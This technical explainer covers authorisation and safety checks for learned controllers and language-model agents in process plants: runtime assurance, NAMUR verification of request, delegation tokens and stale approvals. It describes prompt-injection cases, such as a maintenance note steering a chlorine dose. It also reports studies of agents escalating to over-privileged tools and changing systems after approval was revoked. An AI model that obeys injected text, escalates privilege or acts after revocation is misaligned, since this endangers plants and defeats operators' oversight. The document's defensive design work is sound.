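$$u_{\text{act}}(x) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}}(x) & \text{if } \phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x) \in C_S \\ u_{\text{b}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learned controller proposes an action, $u_{\text{des}}$. The check predicts $\phi_1^{u_{\text{des}}}(x)$, the state of the process one time step later under that action. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the equipment receives $u_{\text{des}}$ unchanged; otherwise, it receives $u_{\text{b}}$, the command from fallback control.

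Suppose the tank is at 90%, rising by 2 points a minute, and the controller proposes to leave the valve alone for a minute. The level would then be 92% and still rising at the same rate, so it would peak at 96%. The check rejects the proposal and starts closing the valve immediately, which limits the peak to 94%. A permission system that examines only commands to change something would miss this case, because the unsafe action was to do nothing.

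This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. It puts a verified switch between a capable controller that nobody has been able to verify and a simple, verified one. Engineers have developed such designs, known more broadly as runtime assurance, over several decades. Some newer designs replace the switch with a calculation that finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. In the tank, this would close the valve only as far as necessary.

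Since 2014 some American F-16s have carried a system that can override the pilot, much as a plant's gateway can block a learned controller. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, levels the wings and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before the system recovered it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers nonetheless ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Plant operators would probably react in much the same way to a gateway that blocks sensible changes.

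A check interferes less with a learned controller when engineers can prove that a larger set of operating states is safe. For a complicated process, they may be able to certify only a small part of the true safe set, and the controller must then stay within that part. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) address this limit for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their design has several fallback controllers and computes the safe region during operation, according to the situation, which gives the unverified controller more room. They report that the system stayed safe when they injected faults. Whether the method would work in a refinery is an open question.

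Researchers also disagree about which design gives smoother control. Jäger and colleagues associate chattering (rapid back-and-forth corrections) with filters that calculate the closest safe action, whereas Hobbs and colleagues associate it with the Simplex switch and recommend those filters as a solution.

### Where the check fails

The prediction depends on an accurate model of the process. If dirt in the tank's valve halves the speed at which fallback control can slow the rise, a level of 90% rising by 2 points a minute will peak at 98% instead of 94%, even though the check approved everything that led there. Hobbs and colleagues say plainly that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for error by assuming a range of valve speeds and using the worst, though this makes the safe set smaller. They also have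 to update the model when the equipment ages or somebody replaces a part.

A faulty sensor defeats the rule more completely, because the check starts from the wrong state. If the level transmitter sticks at 70%, every proposal looks safe until the water overflows. A limit on how long a reading can stay unchanged should catch that fault. It won't catch a transmitter whose reading still changes but slowly drifts downwards. Detecting that drift requires a second instrument or a comparison of flow in with flow out. The F-16 system doesn't activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed, since bad navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Leaving the system inactive works in an aircraft because the pilot is still flying. In a plant where the check is the only restraint on an AI controller, the AI's control must also end when the check fails.

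Steps that are harmless individually can add up to harm. In the chilled-water example, a controller allowed to change the setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes could move it 48 °C over an eight-hour shift, so a limit on the rate gives little protection without a limit on the value. A correctly computed safe set protects better than a pair of simple limits because it is defined for all later times, so no series of approved steps can lead out of it.

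But the definition covers only the quantities included in the state. Furnace tubes age faster when they run hotter, so a controller that saves fuel by staying near the top of the permitted range may remain within its limits every day and still cause a tube to split after two years. One remedy is to add a running total to the state. In a spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues do this with the remaining fuel, which has its own limit alongside those on position and speed. A plant could count hours above a certain temperature in the same way. Someone would still have to anticipate the need, as they would for two controllers that each stay within their own envelope while drawing on the same steam main.

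### Asking for a change without write access

NAMUR has also published a design in which an outside application cannot write to the core control system at all, whereas an envelope only restricts what it may write. NAMUR Open Architecture leaves the plant's core control system unchanged and adds a separate area where newer software can run for monitoring and optimisation. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) describes a security gateway that, like a data diode, only lets data out of the core. The outside software therefore needs another route for proposing improvements to the process.

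That route is verification of request. NAMUR published its recommendation on the subject, NE 178, on 10 March 2025 (*WG 2.8 Automation Architectures*). It defines six steps a request must pass but doesn't specify how to build them. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) built all six on a single gateway and connected it to a modular plant in a laboratory. An optimiser in the cloud might, for example, send their gateway a request to raise the feed of material A by 30%.

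1. *Authentication and authorisation.* The gateway checks the optimiser's certificate and password, and then whether its role may change feed rates.
2. *Request verification.* A set of true-or-false rules establishes whether the request is complete and its contents valid.
3. *Mapping.* The gateway looks up this type of request in rules that the plant has written and translates it into particular tags. If the recipe is fixed, the feeds of the other materials have to rise in proportion. The gateway rejects any type of request that isn't in the rules.
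4. *Propagation.* The request waits in a priority queue, which the gateway stores on disk so that a power cut doesn't erase it.
5. *Acceptance.* The gateway reads the plant's operating mode and warnings and goes ahead only if the equipment is ready.
6. *Mapping verification.* The gateway reads the current feed rates, calculates the new ones and compares each with its permitted range.

If material A is at 100 kg an hour and material B at 50, the new values are 130 and 65. A program inside the gateway writes both values to the control system if each is within its range, and otherwise writes neither. The optimiser never has a credential for the controller, so someone who stole the optimiser's password could only submit more requests.

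The gateway calculates the final numbers last, from current readings, because the plant may change while a request waits in the queue. Relative changes therefore compound. Two requests for 30% more raise the feed by 69%, and the gateway will catch that only if its permitted range is absolute.

*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) gives a smaller example, based on the draft recommendation, in which the answer to a request depends on the state of the plant. An outside application can make only two requests about a water tank, to open the inlet valve or to close it. A request to close it fails if the water is below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels, because the supply might not come back. The application doesn't know the valve's tag. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request*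 explains that under NE 178 the application learns how its request is progressing but not how the plant works inside. Withholding these details protects the plant from a requester trying to discover them, but it may also leave a legitimate requester unsure why its request failed.

Zhao and colleagues exempt an optimiser from the first step if it runs on the laboratory gateway itself, because only the system's manager can install it there. A plant should be cautious about copying this exemption. It may be reasonable for a fixed calculation, but prompt injection can change what a language-model agent requests without anyone reinstalling the agent.

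Few plants could buy such a system off the shelf. Zhao and colleagues found that practical implementations were scarce and mostly proprietary, and named ABB and Emerson as suppliers. PI, an industrial-communications organisation working with NAMUR and the German electrical industry association ZVEI, sought specialists for a working group in its *Call for Experts NOA Verification of Request* (2025), with registration open until 16 January 2026. A queue of requests also suits an occasional new recipe better than a valve that needs frequent correction. For continuous control, NE 194's limited write access fits better.

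### Why scope was easy to state

The JSR controller's scope is the openings of two valves. Google's software evaluates billions of combinations of settings, but all are for equipment that engineers could list before they switched the software on. Both controllers output a fixed list of numbers, so a check can compare each number with its range, or clamp it by replacing a value outside the range with the nearest one inside.

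A language-model agent produces text, which its tools turn into actions. The same agent might change a setpoint, edit a maintenance record and write to a supplier within a minute. No single numeric range can limit all of these actions, and text can't be clamped the way a setpoint can. The agent also reads text, which exposes it to prompt injection. Prompt injection can't reach a controller that reads only numbers, such as the one on the JSR column, where an intruder would have had to falsify the sensor readings.

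Engineers can recover much of the older simplicity by giving an agent a short list of requests with numbers to fill in, as in the water-tank example. The safe-set rule doesn't depend on what produced a proposal, so it applies equally to a number from a neural network, a language model or a tired operator. It doesn't check whether a permitted number is sensible, and an agent influenced by an attacker could hold a process at the expensive end of its permitted range for weeks. The rule also doesn't cover the agent's e-mail, files or messages to other agents, which need separate limits on tool calls.

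## Identity and limits for language-model agents, from 2023

A learned controller sends its output over a connection that engineers built for it. The language-model agents that companies began connecting to their software in 2023 instead needed a login for every system they worked with. The quickest solution was to let them use someone else's login.

### Borrowed logins

An engineer who starts an agent on her own computer usually runs it inside her session. The agent can open every file, mailbox and control screen that she can, whether or not the task needs them. Otherwise the agent may use a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. Several agents and scripts often share one service account.

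*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from software development. A programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a site that stores software projects, using an older type of access token (a digital pass that stands in for a password) that grants broad permissions. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one project. The token lets it use about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, in every project the programmer can access. An attacker's instruction in a public project reportedly led one such agent to copy its user's private projects and publish them.

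A process engineer's login at a waterworks might cover the dosing setpoints, alarm limits and pump controls of six sites. An agent that uses this login to write a weekly report can change all of these settings, although it only needs to read data. If a setpoint changes at 03:00, the log records either the engineer's name, even if the engineer was asleep, or a shared account, so it doesn't show who or what made the change.

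The alternative is to ask a person to approve each action, but people tire of this. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. Nobody knows how many of those requests should have been refused, but people who approve nearly everything are probably not reading closely.

### How a maintenance note can change the dose

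Broad access is riskier when an outsider can steer the agent. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a shared computer whose compiler had permission to write to the directory holding the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

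Prompt injection produces the same result with ordinary text, as Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 with instructions planted in web pages and e-mails. Suppose a waterworks lets an agent read maintenance notes and write the chlorine setpoint. A contractor can add notes but has no access to the dosing controls. He writes that the outlet sensor has read too high since its last service, and that the setpoint should be 3.0 milligrams per litre until somebody replaces the sensor. The next time the agent investigates a chlorine reading, it finds the note and writes 3.0. The controller receives a well-formed command from an authorised account. The contractor has changed a dose he has no authority over, though he may have written the note in good faith.

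Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore treat prompt injection as a way around access control. They propose tracing, at every tool call, who passed authority to whom and where the information behind the call came from. In the waterworks, the first trace would look proper, running from the engineer to the agent to the dosing controls, and only the second would show that the number 3.0 came from a contractor's note.

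Training a model to ignore all instructions in what it reads would cause problems, because agents need some of them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a tool's documentation works by changing what the agent does. They also object to relying on a model to block unauthorised requests. If a model refuses 99% of them, an attacker can look for the other 1%. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. They recommend doing as many checks as possible with ordinary software that runs outside the model and gives the same answer each time.

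### A key for the agent and a token that names two parties

The plant's software must first identify which agent is making a request. The computer that runs the agent can generate a pair of cryptographic keys, keep the private key in protected storage and register the public key with the plant. When the agent connects, the plant's software sends a new random number. The agent's computer signs it with the private key, and the plant's software verifies the signature with the public key. The language model takes no part in this exchange and has no access to the private key. The key identifies the installation but not the model it uses, so the plant has to check the model version separately.

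An identity doesn't establish that anyone let the agent act. For that, the plant can use OAuth, a common standard that lets a program act for a person without having the person's password. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, added a procedure called token exchange. The agent presents two tokens to an authorisation server, one for the engineer and one for itself. If the plant's policy allows the combination, the server signs a new token with contents such as these:

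```
{
  "sub":   "shift-engineer-17",
  "act":   { "sub": "dosing-agent-3" },
  "aud":   "dosing-gateway",
  "scope": "chlorine-setpoint:write"
}
```

The first line names the person whose authority is being used, and the second names the agent using it. The other lines limit the token to one destination and one kind of action, and another field would give its expiry time. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the engineer. Impersonation is easier to fit to old software, but, as with a borrowed login, the agent's actions appear to be the engineer's.

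The token goes to an enforcement gateway between the agent and the equipment, which checks each request against the grant and blocks any that the grant does not cover. Many controllers can't read a token, so the gateway removes it and sends only the command. Both names remain only in the gateway's records.

South, Marro and colleagues argued for this kind of delegation in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025). Their proposal builds on OAuth and a related login standard. One token identifies the person, another describes the agent, and a third links the two and sets the limits. People could describe those limits in ordinary language, but software would translate them into structured permissions that somebody can review. That review is essential in a plant, because a gateway can't check requests against an instruction as vague as "keep the chlorine sensible".

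A token that names a person can also cap what the agent may do. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system with what they call compound identity. It allows only what three sets of permissions have in common:

$$P_{\text{effective}} = P_{\text{person}} \cap P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{context}}$$

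Suppose an engineer may write 40 tags, the agent's own role covers the chlorine setpoint and one pump, and the context is an open fault report about chlorine. The agent may then write only the chlorine setpoint. An engineer without rights over dosing couldn't obtain them by asking the agent, which prevents the simplest form of the confused deputy problem. The formula doesn't protect against the contractor's note, because the engineer's rights, the agent's role and the context of the fault report all allow a write to the chlorine setpoint.

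Malik and colleagues acknowledge that their design requires the person to have an active session, which is awkward for faults after working hours. This would be a bigger problem at a waterworks, which runs around the clock. A plant could attach the delegation to the post of shift supervisor and have the incoming supervisor accept it at handover, along with the open work permits.

### Sub-grants that can only narrow

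Agents often delegate parts of a job to sub-agents. An agent should be able to pass on less authority than it has, but never more. Token exchange can record the chain of delegation by nesting each earlier agent's name inside the next, but whether each new token must be narrower depends on the server's policy. Under the token exchange standard, the earlier names are for information only and play no part in access decisions.

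Capability tokens can build the narrowing into the token itself. A capability token carries its permission with it, so the gateway need not look up the holder's role. Birgisson and colleagues published a well-known design in *Macaroons* (2014). It uses a function called HMAC, which combines a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key or work backwards. The gateway holds a secret $K$ and starts the chain with an identifier $n$. Each condition $c_i$ then changes the code:

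$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad \sigma_i = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

Suppose the plant gives the dosing agent a token with the condition "chlorine setpoint, 0.6 to 1.0 mg/l" and the code $\sigma_1$. The agent adds the condition "only in normal mode", computes $\sigma_2$, and passes both conditions and $\sigma_2$ to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can't recover $\sigma_1$, so it can't remove the second condition. It can add a condition that allows 0.2 to 5.0 mg/l, but this doesn't widen the permitted range because the gateway requires every condition to hold. The gateway verifies the token by recomputing the chain from $K$.

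Anyone who copies such a token can use it, unless one of its conditions ties it to the holder's key. Narrowing also limits each sub-agent individually but not their combined effect. If an agent may raise the flow by 2% and gives the same permission to ten sub-agents, together they can raise it by more than 20%. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on combined effects as one of the field's two main gaps. Parkinson and colleagues propose that any extra authority an agent takes should use up part of a budget shared by all its sub-agents. Nobody has yet tested this, but it would suit a plant, where the gateway could count all changes to a tag against one total.

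### Work on standards

In February 2026 a centre within NIST published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project and sets no requirements. It was open for comment until 2 April. At the IETF, the WIMSE working group develops standards for identifying programs that call one another across different systems. In March 2026 engineers from several companies submitted a draft to the IETF on authenticating AI agents. The draft mostly combines existing standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless renewed.

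Surapani and colleagues, whose review extends to mid-2026, describe the protocols agents use to communicate as still immature in security and identity. A plant that buys an agent based on a draft protocol may have to replace the identity system long before the pumps it protects. Keeping the agent-specific parts in the gateway would be safer, because they could be updated there without changing the controllers.

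### Five places to limit a request

A token defines what an agent may do in general. To apply least privilege, a plant also has to limit individual requests, which it can do in five places.

| What to limit | In an office | At a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | It can read e-mail but has no tool for deleting it | It has a tool for the chlorine setpoint and none for alarm limits |
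| Whether this step needs the tool | "Send" appears after a person confirms the recipient | The setpoint tool appears after an operator confirms a low reading, and only in normal mode |
| Arguments | Only one named folder | One tag, with values inside its operating envelope |
| Data returned | One message from the mailbox | Two hours of readings from one tag, without notes from other sites |
| A sub-agent's share | It may read one attachment | It may read two sensor tags and write none |

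An agent's limits have to change with the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project and then to summarise it. The agent needs permission to write in the comment box for the first task, but no write access for the second. Somebody has to derive each set of permissions from a request in ordinary language, without letting untrusted text in the agent's memory influence the result. This is easier in plants, where tasks recur and the equipment is known, because engineers can write grants in advance for tasks such as "correct low chlorine" and "explain last night's readings". The model then only has to select a grant, and an operator can confirm the selection.

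Hiding a tool works only if the gateway also refuses calls to it. Malik and colleagues report that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their declared scope because the model had hallucinated capabilities. They also found that permission to call a tool is too broad without limits on its arguments. An agent allowed to query any device could map an entire network. Similarly, an agent that may read any tag in a historian for any period can copy years of process data.

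Limits on returned data also help protect the agent from instructions hidden in that data. The contractor's note could influence the dosing agent only because a tool returned free text. If that tool returned only the date of the last calibration and the measured error, its output could not contain an instruction, but the agent would also lose any useful advice in the notes.

Some risks appear only across several tool calls, as when an agent reads a network diagram and then sends an e-mail. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that checks each call against the agent's identity, the call's arguments and the session history. The paper reports no measurements. The server decides on each call, but software installed beside the agent enforces the decision, so an agent that can run commands on its own computer might bypass that software. A plant should therefore enforce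 the decision at the gateway.

### Showing a tool only when someone has authorised it

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested the second limit in the table. They described each tool by what must be true before it is used, what becomes true after it is used, how risky it is, and which authorisation it needs. At every step, their filter searches for a sequence of tools that reaches the goal and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. A risky tool stays hidden until its authorisation exists.

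The test used 100 simulated tools for e-mail, calendars and files. In each of 80 tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. The researchers added malicious instructions in three wordings, which made 240 trials for each method and model. When the filter checked only whether the step needed a tool, all seven language models made the risky call in 25% of trials. When it also checked authorisation, none made the risky call, and they still completed every task that required an authorised risky action.

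Twenty of the 80 tasks were built around a risky shortcut, and those were the tasks that failed, so the 25% doesn't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The zero is nearly guaranteed by design, since an agent can't call a tool that the system withholds. The useful finding is that the tasks could still be completed without the withheld tools.

The result depends on who can create an authorisation. Iyer and Babu found that the protection fails when injected text can forge one. In the waterworks, the operator may set "operator confirmed" with a button on the screen, but text in a maintenance note must not be able to set it, however official it sounds.

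Setting the penalty for risk too low can also block legitimate work. The filter gives each tool a weight of $1 + \lambda r$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty and $r$ is 0, 1 or 4 depending on the tool's risk, and picks the route with the lowest total. Suppose one route uses a single high-risk tool and another uses three harmless ones. The first has a total of $1 + 4\lambda$ and the second a total of 3, so the filter prefers the harmless route only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the filter kept choosing risky shortcuts and then refusing them for lack of authorisation, and half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed.

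### What agents choose when a stronger tool is available

A gateway can allow two tools that would both do the job and leave the choice to the agent. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice in 544 simulated scenarios. Each contained a task, three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needed. Two language models and human reviewers had checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, when the agent first tried them. The researchers counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns while it still had an ordinary one to try.

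Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors caused most of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

In a plant, the ordinary tool might change a setpoint through the supervisory system, which checks the value, while the powerful one writes directly to the controller. An old device that responds slowly would produce the kind of error that led these models to escalate. If the direct tool exists only for emergencies, the gateway should block the agent's access to it rather than rely on the tool's description to deter its use.

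General safety training didn't stop models from using powerful tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues tested a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. It cut one Qwen model's harmful-behaviour score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary use to 27.0%.

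In October 2026 Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models. They tried adding a label to each tool, for example "administer, cost 8/10", and instructing the agent to prefer the least powerful tool. They also counted tasks that agents completed without any powerful tool, since an agent could improve its score in the original test simply by trying all three ordinary tools before escalating. Every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt, so escalation was never necessary. For the five larger models, the label and instruction together had these effects:

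| Model | Powerful tool used too early: before → after | Finished without a powerful tool: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Labels alone mostly delayed escalation. The share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early fell by 19.3 percentage points, but late use rose by 15.1 points. Labels about response times didn't reduce early use on any model, so the reduction depended on what the labels said, not just on the extra text. For GPT-5.2 and Claude, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction and labels together, though not always by much.

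Claude's completion rate was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. Plant operators might welcome this behavior. When three commands to a dosing system fail, reporting to the operator is often the right response, though not if the process is drifting and nobody reads the report.

The exact percentages should be treated with caution. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the original study. The two teams had set up and run their models differently, so a plant would have to test the model and settings it intends to use.

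### How few tools an agent needs

Removing powerful tools from the list altogether avoids the choice, provided that the agent can still work. Counting how often an agent uses each tool is a poor way to decide which to remove. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead measure what happens when a tool is missing. They define the necessity of a tool as

$$N = P(\text{success} \mid \text{tool available}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{tool removed})$$

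and estimate it by running tasks repeatedly in a simulated environment that resets after each run. In one example, an agent searched the logs for a failed software release and filed a report. It used a command-line tool in 31% of runs, yet removing that tool made no measurable difference, because the agent read the logs another way. Removing the file reader cut its success rate from 93% to 5%.

PRISM groups similar tasks into roles and gives each role a short list of tools. Luo and colleagues tested it on 325 tasks with four older models, including GPT-4o:

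| | All tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Average tools available per role | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| High-risk tools within an attacker's reach | 100% | 15.9% |

In the last row, an attacker has taken over one tool and uses its output to reach others. In a separate test with 486 injected instructions, agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases when they had all tools and in 6.1% with PRISM. Most of the remaining failures, like the contractor's note, involved tasks that needed write access, so shortening the tool list can't prevent them.

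The average loss of 1.2 percentage points in completed tasks was not statistically significant, but PRISM did worse on the benchmark with the most tools and the highest share of risky ones, where agents completed 71.3% of tasks. A more important problem in a plant is that the method judges tools by the tasks in its sample, so a drain valve that operators need twice a year may look unnecessary in a thousand ordinary runs. Engineers would have to add rare faults to the sample, and they would need a good simulator because they cannot reset a real furnace after each trial.

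### Results from production, and what the checks cost

Malik and colleagues describe a compound-identity system that has been in daily use for eight months and covers more than 20 agents. The equipment is computer networks in the data centres of a large cloud provider, evidently their employer, Microsoft, although the paper's title refers to critical infrastructure. For every request, the system checks membership of the platform, the tool, the function, the arguments and the circumstances, such as whether an incident is open. Any of these checks can block the request.

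They report no unauthorised writes in those eight months, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the rules forbid agents to write to network devices or core platform services at all. An agent that finds a remedy for one of these passes it to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have written and tested. The system also blocked all 47 attempts to gain extra privileges that it detected, but the number it missed is unknown. The result supports an arrangement like NAMUR's verification of request, in which the agent proposes a change and simpler software carries it out. It is weak evidence of what would happen if agents could write to the equipment themselves.

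The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% finished within 8.1 milliseconds. That delay makes no difference to an agent that adjusts a setpoint every five minutes. It would be too long for the fastest protective messages on electrical grids, but an agent should not send those. Waiting for human approval takes far longer, and the agent's extra steps may too. In Iyer and Babu's test, models processed about 17% more text under the authorisation condition.

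The system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. If that rate holds for the roughly 450 operations the agents perform each day, they will face one or two wrong refusals daily. In a cloud network, this may only delay a diagnosis. In a plant, when refusals happen matters more than how often, because they are most likely in unusual conditions that the policy didn't anticipate, and the process often needs a quick correction in those conditions. A plant should give operators a direct way to make any change that the gateway refuses the agent.

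Somebody also has to maintain the rules. At first a central team did this for the cloud provider's tools, and a typical change took 5.3 days. After each tool's own team took over its rules, a typical change took 0.8 days, and conflicts between policies fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month. Malik and colleagues warn that this relies on every team knowing enough about security. A plant could likewise let its dosing engineers write the dosing rules, but changes shouldn't take effect within 30 seconds of approval, as they do at the cloud provider. A wider chlorine limit has to go through management of change first, and the operators on shift need to know about it before it takes effect.

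All of these figures come from simulated software tools or from a computer network. None of the experiments included a controller that ignores a command, a valve that sticks halfway or a sensor that drifts, and an agent may respond quite differently to such faults than to a "try again" error message. A plant can reproduce many of these faults by connecting the agent and gateway to spare controllers and a process simulator. It should record wrong refusals in these tests as carefully as wrong permissions, especially during simulated emergencies.

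## Expiry, renewal and revocation of an agent's authority

A gateway can check an agent's key, its token and the size of every step, and still enforce a permission that should already have ended. The duration of an agent's permission is harder to settle than that of a fitter's paper permit, because an agent's authority has several parts that end at different times.

### Four durations that people confuse

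| What lasts | Example at a waterworks | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's identity | The key registered to the dosing agent | Retirement of the agent or theft of the key |
| The grant | Permission to adjust the chlorine setpoint during a trial | Its end date, a new model version, or withdrawal by the person who gave it |
| The credential | The token that the agent presents to the gateway | Clock time or a number of writes |
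| One human approval | An operator's consent to one setpoint change | Its use, the passing of a few minutes, or a change in the plant |

An agent's authority can outlast its credentials if they are renewed automatically. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs across a group of computers. Its *Managing Service Accounts* explains that a program has a lasting identity and a token that expires after an hour by default. The system replaces the token before it expires, so a program can run for three years on one-hour tokens. If a plant's gateway renews an agent's token in the same way, somebody has to set a separate end date for the agent's authority.

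A fixed expiry time is the easiest limit to enforce, but it may bear no relation to how long the work takes. Ending a permission when its task ends fits the work better. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a temporary agent for each task and discarding it afterwards, along with any instruction that an attacker has slipped into its memory. It also recommends that extra rights lapse as soon as the action that needed them is over. This would suit a job with a clear end, such as recalibrating one sensor. Keeping chlorine on target is a continuous task, so permission for it also needs an end date. The agent should not decide when a task is finished, because it could keep its rights by leaving the task open.

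A shift change should end any approval that the outgoing operator gave and the agent hasn't used, since the incoming operator doesn't know what the outgoing operator assumed when giving it. When the plant leaves normal operation, the gateway should suspend the grant unless engineers also wrote it for start-up or shutdown. A new model version should end the grant, because the plant issued it based on tests of the old model.

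### Approvals that go stale

Suppose an agent at a chemical plant asks to raise the feed to a reactor. The operator sees ample cooling water and approves. The agent finishes two other steps first, and by the time it sends the command, one of the two cooling pumps has tripped. The approval is genuine and matches the command exactly, but the operator would no longer give it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

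Research on this fault in agents is recent. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap*, which uses 66 test tasks, as the first study of it. Their three countermeasures together reduced the rate of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. A survey of security research on coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), includes just two papers in this category.

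*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In five, the product still relied on an approval after something relevant had changed. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after somebody had rewritten the file. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. One product displayed a command but hid some of its arguments. Another ran a command on a different machine from the one in the approval. In a plant, that could start the wrong pump.

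Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a change for themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to software services. Partway through, somebody withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some could look up the current status. The table shows how many runs out of 36 ended with an unauthorised change. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some runs.

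| Model | No signal | Notice | Status available on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The larger models nearly always respected a notice, but all except GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't check the status. Putting the plant's condition on a screen that the agent can consult is therefore weak protection. Sending the agent a notice of every relevant change in that condition is better, and having the gateway check the agent's authority is better still. When the software that made a change checked the authority at that moment, no unauthorised change went through, but this follows from the design, since the check and the scoring used the same rule.

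Ordinary performance tests can miss an agent that keeps acting after its authority is revoked. In three tasks from a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the first change. Four of the five models made the change anyway, every time, and got full marks because the benchmark's scorer compares only the final database with the expected one. A plant's acceptance test should fail an agent that changes a setpoint after losing its authority, even if the new value is correct.

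### Tying an approval to one action and its conditions

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) describes a reference design for agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. When an agent proposes a disruptive change to a live system, the gateway holds the request for a person to review. The reviewer sees who asked for the change and why, the exact arguments, and a preview of the result. An approval expires, and it applies to a hash of the tool and its arguments, a short fingerprint that changes if either of them changes. The agent therefore can't use approval for one command to send another.

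The design includes a circuit breaker that refers the problem to a person after repeated failures or when a change doesn't improve the reading that prompted it. This would be useful in a plant when, for example, an agent raises the chlorine dose and the reading doesn't change. The pump or the sensor may be faulty, and raising the dose again is the wrong response. But the breaker has to wait at least as long as the water takes to travel from the dosing point to the sensor before it checks the result.

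Podala Narasimha designed this for computer clusters, not plants, and reports no measurements of how well it works. Two of its protections are hard to transfer to plants. The cluster's control software repeats some of the gateway's checks, which an old plant controller can't do. The design also favours changes that people can review and reverse, but many physical changes can't be reversed.

A hash also can't show that a cooling pump has tripped, because it covers only the command. Under Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorisation, the system can make a change only if, at that moment, it has a live approval for that exact action and the facts behind the approval still hold.

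A single approval must be both live and valid for the current recipe to authorize a command. Suppose an operator approves a higher feed rate while the reactor runs recipe A, and the plant then switches to recipe B. A supervisor approves the same increase for recipe B but withdraws the approval a minute later. A gateway that checks the two conditions separately could count the operator's approval as live and the supervisor's as matching the recipe, and so accept the command even though no live approval covers it.

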